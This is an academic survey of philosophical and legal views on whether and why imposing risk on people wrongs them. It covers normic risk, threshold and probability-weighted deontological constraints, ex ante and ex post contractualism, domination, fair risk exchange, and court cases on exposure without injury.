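Smith mentions in a footnote to his paper on rights that someone could accept both versions of the High-Risk Thesis. People would then have a right against any act that is likely to harm them and also against any act whose harm would be normal. This would protect the tenant but not the people near the fenced river, since each of them faces only a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

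A probability threshold also brings back the question of what counts as a single act. Suppose a man makes toast every day for 50 years. Each slice carries a one-in-a-billion risk to his neighbour, but together the 18,250 slices carry a risk of about one in 55,000, well above the threshold of one in 500,000. His habit therefore infringes a right even though no single slice does. Normic risk doesn't add up in this way, so on that measure the habit is no riskier than one slice. That seems correct for toast, but the same feature gives the wrong result about the roof.

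### One bullet or five

Hirvelä and Paterson object to the notion of normic risk itself. They imagine someone who will lose a large sum if a die lands on one. Throwing a six-sided die is surely riskier for her than throwing a twelve-sided one, but the normic risk is the same because it would be equally normal for either die to land on one. They also object that the normic risk of a fair coin landing heads would be as high as that of it landing either heads or tails, which is certain to happen.

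In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) responds by extending the scale. A harm that happens in some of the most normal worlds but not in others now has a normic risk of zero, the midpoint. The risk is positive if the harm's failure to happen would need a special explanation, and negative if its happening would need one. Tossing heads is therefore at the midpoint, and tossing either heads or tails is above it. Playing Russian roulette with a full cylinder is now riskier than with one bullet. Smith adds that a risk at the midpoint still counts as high when the harm is as bad as death.

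However, this revision doesn't distinguish between one bullet and five. In either case, it would be normal for the gun to fire or not to fire, so the normic risk is at the midpoint. Yet playing with five bullets is much worse. Smith has to explain the difference by probability, and Hirvelä and Paterson object that anyone who accepts more than one kind of risk needs to say when to use each kind. They note that O'Sullivan and Mace have tried to answer this objection.

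Smith's theory of rational choice suggests an answer. In this theory, normic risk determines which outcomes people must consider, and probability determines how much weight each one gets. Similarly, normic risk could determine whether someone has a right against an act, and probability could help to determine how strong the right is. The sleeper would then have a stronger right against five bullets than against one.

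But she would then have a very weak right against the game with 100,000 revolvers, and we would need to explain why a little fun for the player couldn't override it. Smith can say that mere pleasure is never the kind of reason that can justify infringing a right, however weak. This is consistent, and it would also explain why the size of the audience doesn't matter. A more serious purpose might still justify the game. For instance, a one-in-600,000 chance of death might be acceptable if the player could save someone's leg by playing.

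Hirvelä and Paterson prefer a single measure that combines probability with how similar each possible world is to the actual one. They weight each world by its similarity, and define the risk of a harm as the total weight of the worlds where it happens divided by the total weight of all worlds. Smith replies that this doesn't help with the revolvers, because if the 600,000 possible positions of the bullet are equally risky, each must have a risk of one in 600,000, as on the ordinary view.

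### How much of the act to describe

Whether a harm needs special explanation depends on how we describe the act. A fire would need one if we say only that a man is making toast, but not if we add that he is using a toaster with a frayed cable next to an open can of petrol. Smith acknowledges that different descriptions of the same act can give different risks. He thinks the right descriptions are fairly clear in his examples, but that a complete ethics of risk would need a principle for choosing them.

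If we include every fact about the situation, every harm that happens will look normal, because the description will contain its explanation. But if we include only what the agent has noticed, careless people will escape blame for hazards they should have seen. Oberdiek's standard of reasonable evidence and investigation would be a sensible compromise. The man with the frayed cable would then impose a high normic risk even if he never looked at the cable, but a man whose new toaster has a hidden fault would not.

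Another difficulty is that statistics alone can't make a harm abnormal. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson raised the example of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials give off, usually in tiny amounts. Smith replies that if one batch of material gave off a lot, we wouldn't need a special explanation just because we knew the average was low. We would need one only if we had more than statistics, such as a test that had found the batch safe.

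This reply is reasonable, but it seems to make Smith's right too demanding. Suppose a woman lays an untested stone floor in a block of flats, and only one stone floor in a billion gives off enough radon to cause cancer in the neighbours. By Smith's reasoning, it would need no special explanation if her floor were the dangerous one. Laying it would therefore infringe her neighbours' rights, even though it is no riskier than making toast.

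Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that people should never ignore the most extreme risks. Smith disagrees, and imagines a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so there is a tiny chance that she will crash into an envoy's car, disrupt urgent negotiations and trigger a nuclear war. Smith thinks she may ignore this chance and go to the better shop. That seems right for such a far-fetched chain of events. But it doesn't follow that people may ignore every catastrophe that would need a special explanation, because such a catastrophe can still be fairly likely, as with the roof.

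### What the right would protect

Smith shows that his thesis fits many of our judgements about risk, but it is less clear why people would have such a right. He offers only a tentative explanation, based on responsibility. If making toast leads to a neighbour's death, part of the cause is something like faulty wiring, which the toaster's owner did not know about or control, so he is not fully responsible. If the roulette player kills the sleeper, he is fully responsible, however many revolvers there were.

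This connection seems real, but it may not be enough to support the right. Anyone who agrees with Thomson that people can infringe claims blamelessly already separates rights from responsibility, and would need a reason to link them in cases of risk. The roulette player's responsibility for a death also doesn't establish what he owes the sleeper if the sleeper survives.

It is also unclear which of the sleeper's interests the right protects. Suppose a short drive past her house has a one-in-a-million chance of killing her, and a game with ten million revolvers has a one-in-60-million chance. If she had to face one of these and cared only about staying alive, she would choose the game. But on Smith's view she has a right against the game and not against the drive, so the right can't simply protect her interest in survival.

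Perhaps the right protects a person from others who leave her life to chance. The driver relies on his brakes and his attention to keep her safe, while the roulette player relies only on luck. This resembles Steigleder's emphasis on control, and it would explain why adding revolvers doesn't help. But Smith would have to show that her interest in not having her life left to chance, which is different from her interest in staying alive, is important enough to support a right.

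### Fitting the right to the person

Lisa Hecht's research project at Stockholm University ties the strength of a right to its holder's attitude to risk, so it doesn't draw a single line between high and low risks for everybody. Hecht adapts an idea of Nozick's about compensation to measure how much someone values what a right protects. The measure is the amount of money that would make a person indifferent between staying safe and accepting the risk with the payment. If one person would want £1,000 to accept a risk and another would want £10 to accept the same risk, the first has a stronger interest in avoiding it.

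But the sum people ask for also depends on how much money they have. A poor woman might accept £10 because she needs it, and it would be unjust if this gave her a weaker right. The measure could also give an extremely anxious neighbour a strong right against someone making toast. Hecht plans to consider whether to exclude unreasonable attitudes, but recognises that this might make the measure objective again.

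People's choices can also be hard to interpret. Hecht notes that someone who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood may seem to care less about being robbed, but protesters who risk prison under an oppressive regime may do so because they value freedom more than other people do. Hecht also accepts that this account makes it easier to justify harming people who take risks, which many will see as blaming victims. Hecht answers that we should sometimes treat cautious and daring people alike for other reasons, even though their rights differ in strength.

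None of this explains what is wrong with low-risk roulette. Many people accept a one-in-600,000 chance of death to save a little time or money, so by Hecht's measure most of them would have only a weak right against the game. But a sleeper who would have taken the same risk for £10 could still object to her housemate firing a gun at her head.

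## Prohibiting dangerous acts without a right against risk

Even if people have no right against risk, endangering them can be wrong because of what might happen, whether or not harm follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes Frank Jackson's own version of the example about Jill, the doctor. She has one drug that will very probably ease John's skin complaint and two others, one of which will cure it completely while the other will kill him. She can't tell which of the two is which. She ought not to give him either one, even if the one she picks happens to cure him.

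Thomson similarly condemned roulette as imposing a high risk without justification. But she did not say how high a risk must be, or why the pleasure of a large enough audience couldn't justify the game. Other philosophers have tried to say more.

### Extending the constraint against killing

Most people who believe in deontological constraints accept one against killing innocent people. It forbids acts that are certain to kill, but the roulette player's act had only a one-in-six chance of killing. We therefore need to know how the constraint applies to acts that might kill.

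A constraint against killing would rule out driving and cooking if it forbade every act with some chance of killing. If it forbade only acts that are certain to kill, it would allow Russian roulette with five bullets in six chambers. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney rejects both kinds of rule. He also rejects a rule that depends on whether the act will actually breach the constraint, because people could not use it to decide what to do.

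A threshold seems more sensible, such as a rule that nobody may do anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. This forbids ordinary Russian roulette, where the chance of death is about 17 per cent, and allows people to make toast. The rule resembles the High-Risk Thesis, except that the agent need not owe it to anyone to stay within the limit. Like that thesis, it allows roulette with a pile of revolvers large enough to bring the chance of death down to 10 per cent or less.

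In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise a different problem for thresholds. (Michael Smith is not the Martin Smith who defends normic risk.) In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain by separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. A marksman believes that he ought to kill a skier who is trying to kill the people below, but that he must never kill one who doesn't realise what he is doing. He can't be sure which kind each skier is.

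Suppose each skier has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent, and that these chances are independent. With a limit of 10 per cent, the marksman ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second. But if he shoots both, the chance that he kills at least one innocent person is:

1 − (0.92 × 0.92) = 0.1536

This is about 15 per cent, which is over the limit, so he ought not to shoot both. But shooting both is just shooting the first and shooting the second, and if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, it seems he ought to do both.

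Changing the limit doesn't help. A limit of 50 per cent would allow each of two shots with a 40 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, but together they would have a 64 per cent chance of doing so.

### Whether to add the risks together

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the marksman should not add the two risks together, because they fall on different people. Each skier has a claim not to be killed if he is innocent, but the two skiers do not form a combined person with a further claim.

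Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to this reply with the case of a man who wants to drive to a shop for new running shoes. If he drives, he will release a virus that travels quickly around the world until it reaches the one person who isn't immune to it at that moment, and kills them. Someone will almost certainly die, although each person's chance of being the victim is only about one in seven billion. The man clearly should not drive.

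Anyone who wants a constraint that does not rest on claims also cannot give the reply. If the constraint is only a rule about what the marksman may do, it is hard to see why he should calculate a separate chance of breaking it for each person he might kill.

Tarsney suggests that we judge each choice separately, and judge a combination of choices only by the choices it contains. He thinks deontologists already reason like this. They hold that a person must not tell a lie now, even if it would prevent him from telling five equally bad lies later. On this view, the marksman may shoot both skiers because each shot is permissible when judged separately.

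But suppose he is so skilful that he could kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney says he would still be making two choices, and compares him to someone with four buttons. The first sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, the second steals $1,000 from a large corporation for charity, the third does both, and the fourth does neither. Someone who presses the third button makes two moral choices with one press.

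In the remaining case, the marksman can only kill both skiers with one bullet or leave both alone. He has a single choice with a 15 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, so he must not shoot. Tarsney's view therefore implies that the marksman may kill both skiers with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but argues that anyone who believes in absolute constraints must accept something equally strange.

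Tarsney's argument begins with someone who takes a 1 per cent chance of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. If that is permissible, a thousand people may each do it on separate occasions, although there is about a 99.996 per cent chance that at least one innocent person will die. It then seems that one person may take the same thousand risks over her lifetime, or all at once, or by pressing a single button. If so, it is hard to see why she may not press the button when she knows that exactly ten innocent people will die, or when she knows their names. But then she may kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, so the constraint isn't absolute. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop the argument is between making a thousand choices at once and making one choice with the same results.

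This argument is a problem only for absolutists. Thomson and McCarthy can accept its conclusion, because they think a great enough good can justify killing. They still have to say how much good it takes to justify a small chance of killing someone.

### Where a threshold could come from

A threshold also seems arbitrary, since it is hard to believe that an act with a 10 per cent chance of killing is permissible and one with an 11 per cent chance is not. Tarsney tries to derive a limit from a principle of rational choice called stochastic dominance. Roughly, we should not choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one of them.

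He applies this to a man who can't remember whether he promised to help a friend paint her house. Apart from any promise, going to a game instead would be worth 20 to the man, and painting would be worth 5. If he did promise, keeping the promise is better than any pleasure and breaking it is worse than any inconvenience. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that he promised. Each option then has a 50 per cent chance of being worth at least 20, but painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50 per cent chance of that. Painting is also the only option that could keep a promise, so the man should paint. If the chance that he promised falls to 49 per cent, the game has a 51 per cent chance of being worth at least 20, against 49 per cent for painting, and the principle no longer rules out the game.

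This justifies having a threshold, but does not set it at a useful level for acts that might kill. Applied to a six-chamber revolver, it would rule out roulette only with three or more bullets. Tarsney recognises that the limit is too lenient when the stakes are serious, such as when a judge thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent. He presents it as a minimum that deontologists can add to, and says that the limit can be much lower when people are also uncertain about the value of their options in other respects. An argument against roulette with one bullet would have to rely on one of these additions.

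### Multiplying by the chance of killing

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar would replace the threshold with a rule that a reason against killing counts in proportion to the chance that the act will kill. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk in the same way, but Lazar is concerned with moral reasons in general and does not assume that every risk infringes a right.

To apply this to the skiers, suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 20 others. An 8 per cent chance of killing one person then requires a benefit of at least 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 lives. Each shot saves ten, so the marksman may shoot each skier. Shooting both requires a benefit of 3.2 lives and saves 20. The required benefit and the number of lives saved both double, so if each shot is permissible, shooting both is too.

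Lazar also argues against letting people ignore small chances. Firefighters sometimes start controlled fires to remove dry vegetation, and these can spread out of control if the weather changes. Suppose firefighters may ignore anything with less than a 1 per cent chance of happening, and the chance of dangerous weather is 5 per cent. They could divide dangerous weather into ten kinds by wind strength and direction, each with a 0.5 per cent chance, and then ignore all ten. Anyone who proposes a threshold therefore needs to specify how finely people may divide the possibilities, and there is no obvious way to do that.

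Multiplying the badness of a violation by its probability doesn't work for an absolute constraint. If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad, so is a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one, and the constraint would again forbid everyday acts such as making toast. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes the underlying difficulty for absolutists, who want to say that good results can justify a small risk of breaching a duty but not a large one. But if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, it seems that some larger amount should outweigh a larger risk.

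Those who accept overridable constraints have difficulty with very small risks instead. On the figures above, the one-in-600,000 game needs a benefit of only 1/30,000 of a life to be justified, and many people would accept that much danger for an enjoyable day out. Lazar could answer that we should also count the disrespect the player shows. He holds that killing an innocent person in war is worse the more likely the victim was to be innocent, because taking a bigger risk with someone's life shows less respect for them. But this makes the disrespect depend on the size of the risk, and what seems disrespectful about the game hardly changes when the player adds more revolvers.

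### Endangering as a separate kind of act

Tenenbaum thinks deontologists have no reason to multiply. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants as much of something as possible, as an investor wants money, but a deontologist who condemns lying is not trying to minimise the number of lies. In Tenenbaum's view, moral rules apply to kinds of intentional act, and a risk can change what kind of act someone performs. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different acts, each with its own rule. For example, people might be allowed to endanger a life only to secure a very significant good, but to impose a trivial risk to secure a small good.

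The size of a risk does not always determine whether an act endangers someone in the relevant sense. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that he may be more likely to kill a man by driving him somewhere than by firing at him from ten metres away. Yet only firing at him endangers him in this sense. This suggests an answer to the case of the 100,000 revolvers, since a man who points one of them at a sleeper and pulls the trigger seems to be endangering her, however many revolvers there are.

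This approach doesn't explain what makes an act endangering. Tenenbaum suggests that driving may be different because it is essential to so many activities. But Smith's case of the man who plays low-risk roulette in return for toast shows that a useful purpose doesn't always make a game harmless. Without a further test, calling an act "endangering" may only repeat the judgement that it is wrong. Normic risk could be that test, and we could use it to define a constraint without accepting that anyone has a right against risk.

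Tenenbaum also answers the skier problem differently. On the rule he discusses, someone may kill an attacker only if they *know* the attacker is not innocent. The marksman doesn't know this about either skier, so he may not shoot at all, and there are no separate permissions to add up. The rule is strict, since the marksman would have to let 20 people die even though each skier is 92 per cent likely to be a murderer.

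Knowledge doesn't remove the problem altogether, because a soldier may know each time he shoots that his target is an enemy fighter, yet also know that he will eventually make a mistake in a long war. Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act in it would be permissible. He imagines an office worker who sometimes brings his dog to work, knowing that one colleague has a serious allergy. She would be in danger only if the lift broke down while she, the man and the dog were inside, which is very unlikely. If the man then takes a job operating the lift and brings the dog every day, the danger becomes significant. He may still bring the dog occasionally, but not as a regular practice.

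This seems right about the dog, though it doesn't settle on which days he should leave the dog at home. Someone who notices only that today's trip is safe will never find a reason to stop. Tenenbaum answers that once the man realises he is following a practice, he can't ignore it, because the practice is also something he is doing.

### Whether breaking the constraint wrongs the sleeper

A constraint can forbid roulette without settling whether the player wrongs the sleeper. That depends on where the constraint comes from, and Tenenbaum lists several possibilities. One is that moral rules express demands that people are entitled to make on one another. The player would then owe it to the sleeper not to endanger her, so on the standard view of rights she would have a right not to be endangered. Another possibility, which derives from Kant, is that moral rules are conditions that any rational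 choice must meet. A person could break such a rule without wronging anybody in particular.

A Kantian constraint makes it harder to explain why the exposed person's consent matters. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation because the patient agreed to it, and the rule would need an exception for this. Force is easier to justify, since a bystander can appeal to the sleeper's claim not to be killed. But this justification depends on the chance that the gun will fire, so it would support much less force in the game with 100,000 revolvers.

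The player would owe the sleeper no compensation for the risk alone, though a separate duty could apply if he had injured her. Tenenbaum thinks the office worker should apologise to his colleague or compensate her if one of his rare trips with the dog gives her an allergic reaction, even though he acted permissibly. Lazar similarly holds that permissible acts can wrong people and call for an apology or reparation.

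### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, the source of Oberdiek's test of reasonable rejection, gives the exposed person a larger role. T. M. Scanlon developed it as a theory of which acts are right, so we can use it without mentioning rights. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that people can reject a principle only for personal reasons, so they can't add their complaints to other people's.

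We have to decide whether people's complaints against a risky act depend on their prospects beforehand or on what happens to them. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, illustrates the choice with a million children who will all die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. Only one of two vaccines can go into production. The first will certainly save every child but leave each with a bad leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. If the chances are independent, about 1,000 children will die.

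Suppose, for illustration, that a bad leg is a loss of 5 units and death is a loss of 1,000:

| | Loss to each child under the first vaccine | Loss to each child under the second vaccine | Strongest complaint is against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 5 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | the first vaccine |
| Ex post | 5 | 1,000 for about 1,000 children, 0 for the rest | the second vaccine |

Ex ante contractualists, including Frick and Rahul Kumar, compare people's prospects, so they would choose the second vaccine. Any parents concerned only with their own child would also prefer it. Ex post contractualists compare how people fare in the outcomes, so they would choose the first, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a bad leg. Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon originally held an ex post view, and that Michael Otsuka, Sune Holm and Rüger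 have also defended one.

The danger to the children comes from the virus, but the same disagreement arises when people create the danger themselves. Driving will certainly kill someone, and that person will lose more than any one person would lose by giving up driving. An ex post view therefore seems to forbid driving. In *The Luckless and the Doomed*, Holm defends the ex post view as tenable but accepts that it must address this problem.

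An ex post contractualist can avoid prohibiting some risky acts by discounting complaints that will probably never arise. Suppose a pill would cure someone's migraine but has a one-in-100-billion chance of killing a bystander. If we weighed the bystander's death at full strength against the migraine, taking the pill would be prohibited. But we can discount the death heavily because it is so unlikely to happen to anyone. This doesn't help with driving, because driving will almost certainly kill somebody.

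### Knowing who will lose

The ex ante view avoids these results, but its recommendation can change when we learn who would die. Suppose a blood test could show in advance which 1,000 children the second vaccine will fail to save. Before the test, the ex ante view favours the second vaccine. After the test, it would favour the first, because each of these children would be certain to die if the second were used. But everyone knows beforehand that the test will lead to this conclusion, whichever children it identifies. If the identity of the 1,000 doesn't matter, it is strange that learning it should change the decision. It is also strange that someone who wanted to use the second vaccine would have a reason not to do the test.

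Joe Horton, in *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk*, argues against minimising the strongest individual complaint because, in cases of risk, doing so has implausible results whether we measure complaints ex ante or ex post. The vaccine and traffic cases suggest why this is hard to escape. If only the strongest complaint counts, we can avoid forbidding useful activities by looking at people's prospects, but then our verdicts depend heavily on what we happen to know about who will suffer.

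The ex ante view may also allow too much. Imagine that doctors could save the rest of the million children, with no ill effects, by choosing 1,000 at random and performing fatal experiments on them. Each child's prospects would be as good as under the second vaccine. Frick avoids this result by requiring every stage of a plan to be justifiable to each person. Once the doctors have chosen a child, that child faces certain death and can object. The second vaccine passes this test because nobody has to harm an identified child at any stage.

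This distinguishes the two cases, but critics can ask why the stages matter so much if everyone would have agreed to the plan at the start. Rüger argues that contractualists should adopt an ex post view because ex ante contractualism has consequences they would find very hard to accept.

Others propose intermediate views. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Bastian Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, keeps the ex ante view but discounts complaints only by *objective* risk, not by risk that merely reflects our ignorance. If some children's genes already determine that the second vaccine will fail, their complaints count in full, even if nobody knows who they are. If the vaccine's success is instead really a matter of chance, every child has a 0.1 per cent risk and a correspondingly weak complaint.

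Steuwer's distinction has the advantage of making the blood test irrelevant, but it shares a problem with Thomson's measure of risk. If someone else has already spun the revolver and the bullet is not in the firing position, the sleeper's objective risk is zero, so she has no complaint. To avoid this result, Steuwer would have to count the complaint she would have had if the bullet had been in the firing position, as it might have been for all the player knew.

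### The sleeper as someone who can object

Ex ante and ex post contractualists can both condemn ordinary roulette, as Oberdiek does, but like him, they have trouble condemning low-risk roulette. On the ex ante view, the sleeper's complaint may be no stronger than a complaint about a short drive for pleasure. On the ex post view, if everyone followed a principle that allows such games, enough games would eventually kill someone, who could reject the principle. But victims of pleasure driving could then reject a principle that allows driving. Either way, contractualists need a reason, unrelated to the size or chance of the loss, for treating the game differently from the drive.

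When an act is wrong under contractualism, the exposed person has a complaint of her own. Kumar argues that people can wrong someone without harming her, by failing to treat her as she is entitled to expect. On this view, the roulette player wrongs the sleeper, and it seems natural to say that she has a right against his doing so. But, as in Oberdiek's theory, the right does not explain why the act is wrong.

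Consent fits this view well, because a volunteer who agrees to an experiment because she wants to take part has much less reason to reject a principle that allows it. Contractualism can also support the use of force, but it doesn't by itself determine how much. That would depend on which principle of defence nobody could reasonably reject, and the player's interest in not being killed to prevent a tiny risk would also count.

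Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why people should be compensated when they suffer severe harm, through no fault of their own, from activities that benefit society. If driving was justifiable to a pedestrian because of her prospects beforehand, she seems to have no complaint left when a car with faulty brakes hits her. An ex post contractualist can say that we have to justify the injury itself to her, and that compensating her helps to do so.

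An ex ante contractualist could answer that people's prospects are better if drivers must pay for injuries. But that depends on how much the payments cost. Some people might have better prospects if they accepted a small uninsured risk in return for cheaper driving, and the pedestrian who lost her leg would then be entitled to no compensation.

### Being at someone else's mercy

Contractualists compare gains and losses, but the sleeper might object instead that her housemate decided by himself to risk her life. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm (2022) connect the wrong of imposing risks with domination. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her life as he pleases, without having to answer to her, so a master dominates his slave even if he is kind and never uses that power.

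Domination explains why the roulette game is unacceptable even when adding revolvers lowers the risk. The size of the risk matters less than the fact that the player imposed it as he pleased. Domination also explains why playing in secret is worse, since the sleeper can't hold the player to account for something she never discovers.

However, domination consists in having a power, and the housemate could have shot the sleeper on any night. If he already dominated her, pulling the trigger didn't begin the domination. If he didn't, perhaps because the law would punish him for hurting her, it is unclear how a single round changed that. A drunk cyclist who nearly runs into a powerful politician endangers her but hardly dominates her. Domination seems to fit lasting relationships better, such as that between a factory owner and neighbours who have no say over what the factory releases.

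In the cases that domination does fit, the exposed people have a complaint about the owner's power over them rather than about danger. Their consent counts only if they could have refused. Paying them afterwards would not remove the complaint, because the owner could still decide for them and choose how much to pay. They would need some control over the decision. But it is doubtful that they may use serious force against someone merely because he has too much power over them, so the sleeper's right to defend herself would still need another basis.

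### Exchanging risks fairly

Drivers also impose risks on one another without asking, yet few of them feel at each other's mercy. One explanation comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposes in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. I may endanger you by driving because you may do the same to me, and we are both better off than if nobody drove.

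Hansson starts from a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, which a fair exchange can override. But one could adopt the test without the right, and say only that imposing a risk outside a fair exchange is wrong. Either way, the exchange must benefit the particular person at risk, even when the total benefits exceed the total risks.

Roulette fails this test however many revolvers there are, because the sleeper gains nothing from a practice of letting people play it on her. Giving her the same freedom to play it on her housemate wouldn't help unless she wanted that freedom. If a group of friends all enjoyed the game and agreed to play, the exchange might be fair, and the low-risk version would then be much like mountaineering. This test seems to explain the difference between roulette and a pleasure drive better than the size of the risk does, since the two can be equally dangerous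 to her.

The test is harder to apply to people who can't take part in the exchange. A baby imposes hardly any risks on anyone, and someone in a coma may gain nothing from other people's freedom to drive. We could count the baby's future benefits and the patient's benefits from ambulances and deliveries, but the more widely we count benefits, the easier it is to call almost any system advantageous to everyone in it.

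It can also be unclear who has wronged the exposed person. If a town bears most of the danger from a road system and benefits little from it, its residents have a complaint about how society distributes risks. But a visitor who drives carefully through the town does only what careful drivers do elsewhere, and the residents may not stop his car by force. The sleeper, however, can direct her complaint at the roulette player, because no fair system would allow his act.

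Of these alternatives, only Hansson's test gives people a natural reason to expect something in return for bearing a risk even when no harm follows. The residents might receive a better hospital or lower taxes, which would make the system work to their advantage. But such benefits help make the exposure acceptable, so they have to be in place while people bear the risk. Paying the sleeper the next morning would not make the game a fair exchange that she had been part of.

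## What a right against risk would cost industry

The sleeper's housemate can respect her right by leaving the revolver alone, but the owners of a chemical works or a power station can't avoid endangering their neighbours so easily, because even a well-run site has some chance of killing somebody. If the neighbours have a right against risk, the owners may have to get their consent, pay them, or keep the danger below a certain level. The cost depends on which version of the right is correct, and on how much firms already owe people they have endangered but not injured.

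### What firms already owe for exposure without injury

Firms usually owe such people no damages. In the English case Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority (1987), a 13-year-old boy hurt his hip in a fall, and a hospital took five days to diagnose the injury. He developed a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75 per cent chance that prompt treatment would have made no difference, and awarded him a quarter of the full damages for the chance he had lost. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned the award because the fall had more probably than not caused the disability. Handfield and Pisciotta count Hotson among the cases where the usual rules about causation can lead to morally objectionable results.

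In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the US Supreme Court considered whether people could sue over a risk of harm that had not materialized. A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people's files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, but had sent only 1,853 of those files to businesses. The Court held that the other 6,332 people could not sue for damages in federal court merely because someone might have seen their files. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. If she never noticed the driver, this is a case of pure risk imposition.

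The Court accepted that people facing a serious and imminent risk may ask a judge to stop it, but US federal courts can't normally make anyone pay for a risk once it has passed. The reckless driver may still have wronged the woman, since the Court was deciding only who may bring a case.

Courts are more divided about medical monitoring, in which people exposed to a toxic substance ask for the cost of regular tests. In Metro-North v. Buckley (1997), the Supreme Court refused a lump sum for tests to a railway worker who had breathed asbestos dust but was not ill. Ten years earlier, in Ayers v. Township of Jackson, New Jersey's highest court had allowed residents to recover the cost of tests after a landfill contaminated their wells, but refused them damages for the added risk of illness. Even in New Jersey, then, the award covered only the tests the risk made necessary, and someone who never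 learned of the risk would have had no tests to pay for.

Criminal law can punish someone for creating a risk even if no one is harmed. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, makes it an offence to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury. It presumes recklessness and danger when a person knowingly points a firearm at someone, whether or not he thinks it is loaded. The offence covers the roulette player even though the sleeper survived. It would rarely cover a factory, because a person is reckless under the code only if he consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

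Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires firms, including those that run factories, to protect the public from risks to their health and safety as far as is reasonably practicable. A firm can commit an offence without hurting anybody. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over a badly maintained cooling system that might have released the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. However, people cannot sue a firm under the Act for breaching this general duty. Inspectors from bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, enforce it. Legally, the duty resembles a constraint against endangering people that does not depend on their having a claim against being endangered.

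Governments have duties of their own, and the leading judgment on them is the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004). The case concerned an accident at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed several of the applicant's relatives, two years after experts had warned of the danger. The Court held that the right to life requires states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, and stressed the public's right to information about them. The Turkish government objected that merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station could then violate someone's right to life. The Court replied that the remoteness of a danger affects whether a state has done enough, but not whether the right to life applies.

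People had died at the tip, so the Court did not have to decide what states owe people who are only exposed to a risk. But in Guerra v. Italy (1998) it had ruled that Italy violated the right to respect for private and family life by not telling people who lived near a fertiliser factory about the dangers. In a guide to its environmental cases, the European Court of Human Rights (2025) lists exposure to a risk of environmental damage as one way to be a "potential victim". A factory's neighbours may therefore be entitled to protection and information from their government, but not to payment from the factory.

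### Asking a million neighbours

If a plant exposes each of a million neighbours to a one-in-a-million chance of death every year, it kills an average of one of them a year.

If the neighbours' right means that the plant may not run without their consent, it will almost certainly close. Suppose each neighbour is 99.99 per cent likely to agree, and that they decide independently. The chance that they all agree is:

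0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10^−44

If the owners need consent from a million neighbours, each independently 99.99 per cent likely to agree, the chance that everyone agrees is about 4 in 10^44. On average, 100 people would refuse. For even a 50 per cent chance of unanimous agreement, each neighbour's chance of refusing would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. A workshop with only 100 neighbours, each 99.99 per cent likely to agree, would have a 99 per cent chance of getting everyone's consent. The requirement is therefore hardest to meet for activities that affect many people, even if the risk to each of them is tiny.

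Some people might refuse consent even though they don't mind the risk. Any one neighbour could close the plant by refusing, so each could demand most of its profits in return for agreeing. Nozick thought it unfair to deny people the chance to bargain for a share of the benefits, but here a million people could each demand nearly all of them. This veto gives them much more power than they need to protect themselves from a one-in-a-million risk.

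McCarthy avoids this result because he thinks people need not ask for consent when asking would be too burdensome. But then the owners of a plant would have to ask if it had ten neighbours and not if it had a million. It seems odd that a firm could escape the duty by endangering more people. McCarthy can say that the larger plant still needs a better justification, since it burdens more people, but a better justification does not give any of them a say.

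If 99.99 per cent of the plant's million neighbours supported it, they would easily win a referendum. The other 100 would still not have consented, however, and a majority can't waive someone else's right. A fair vote might be a good reason to override the objectors' rights, but the plant's owners could still owe them something for the risk.

### Paying every neighbour every year

Under the Direct Payment Rule, the owners would pay every neighbour for bearing the risk. To calculate the payment, we can use the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on safety. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $14.2 million. This doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for that sum.

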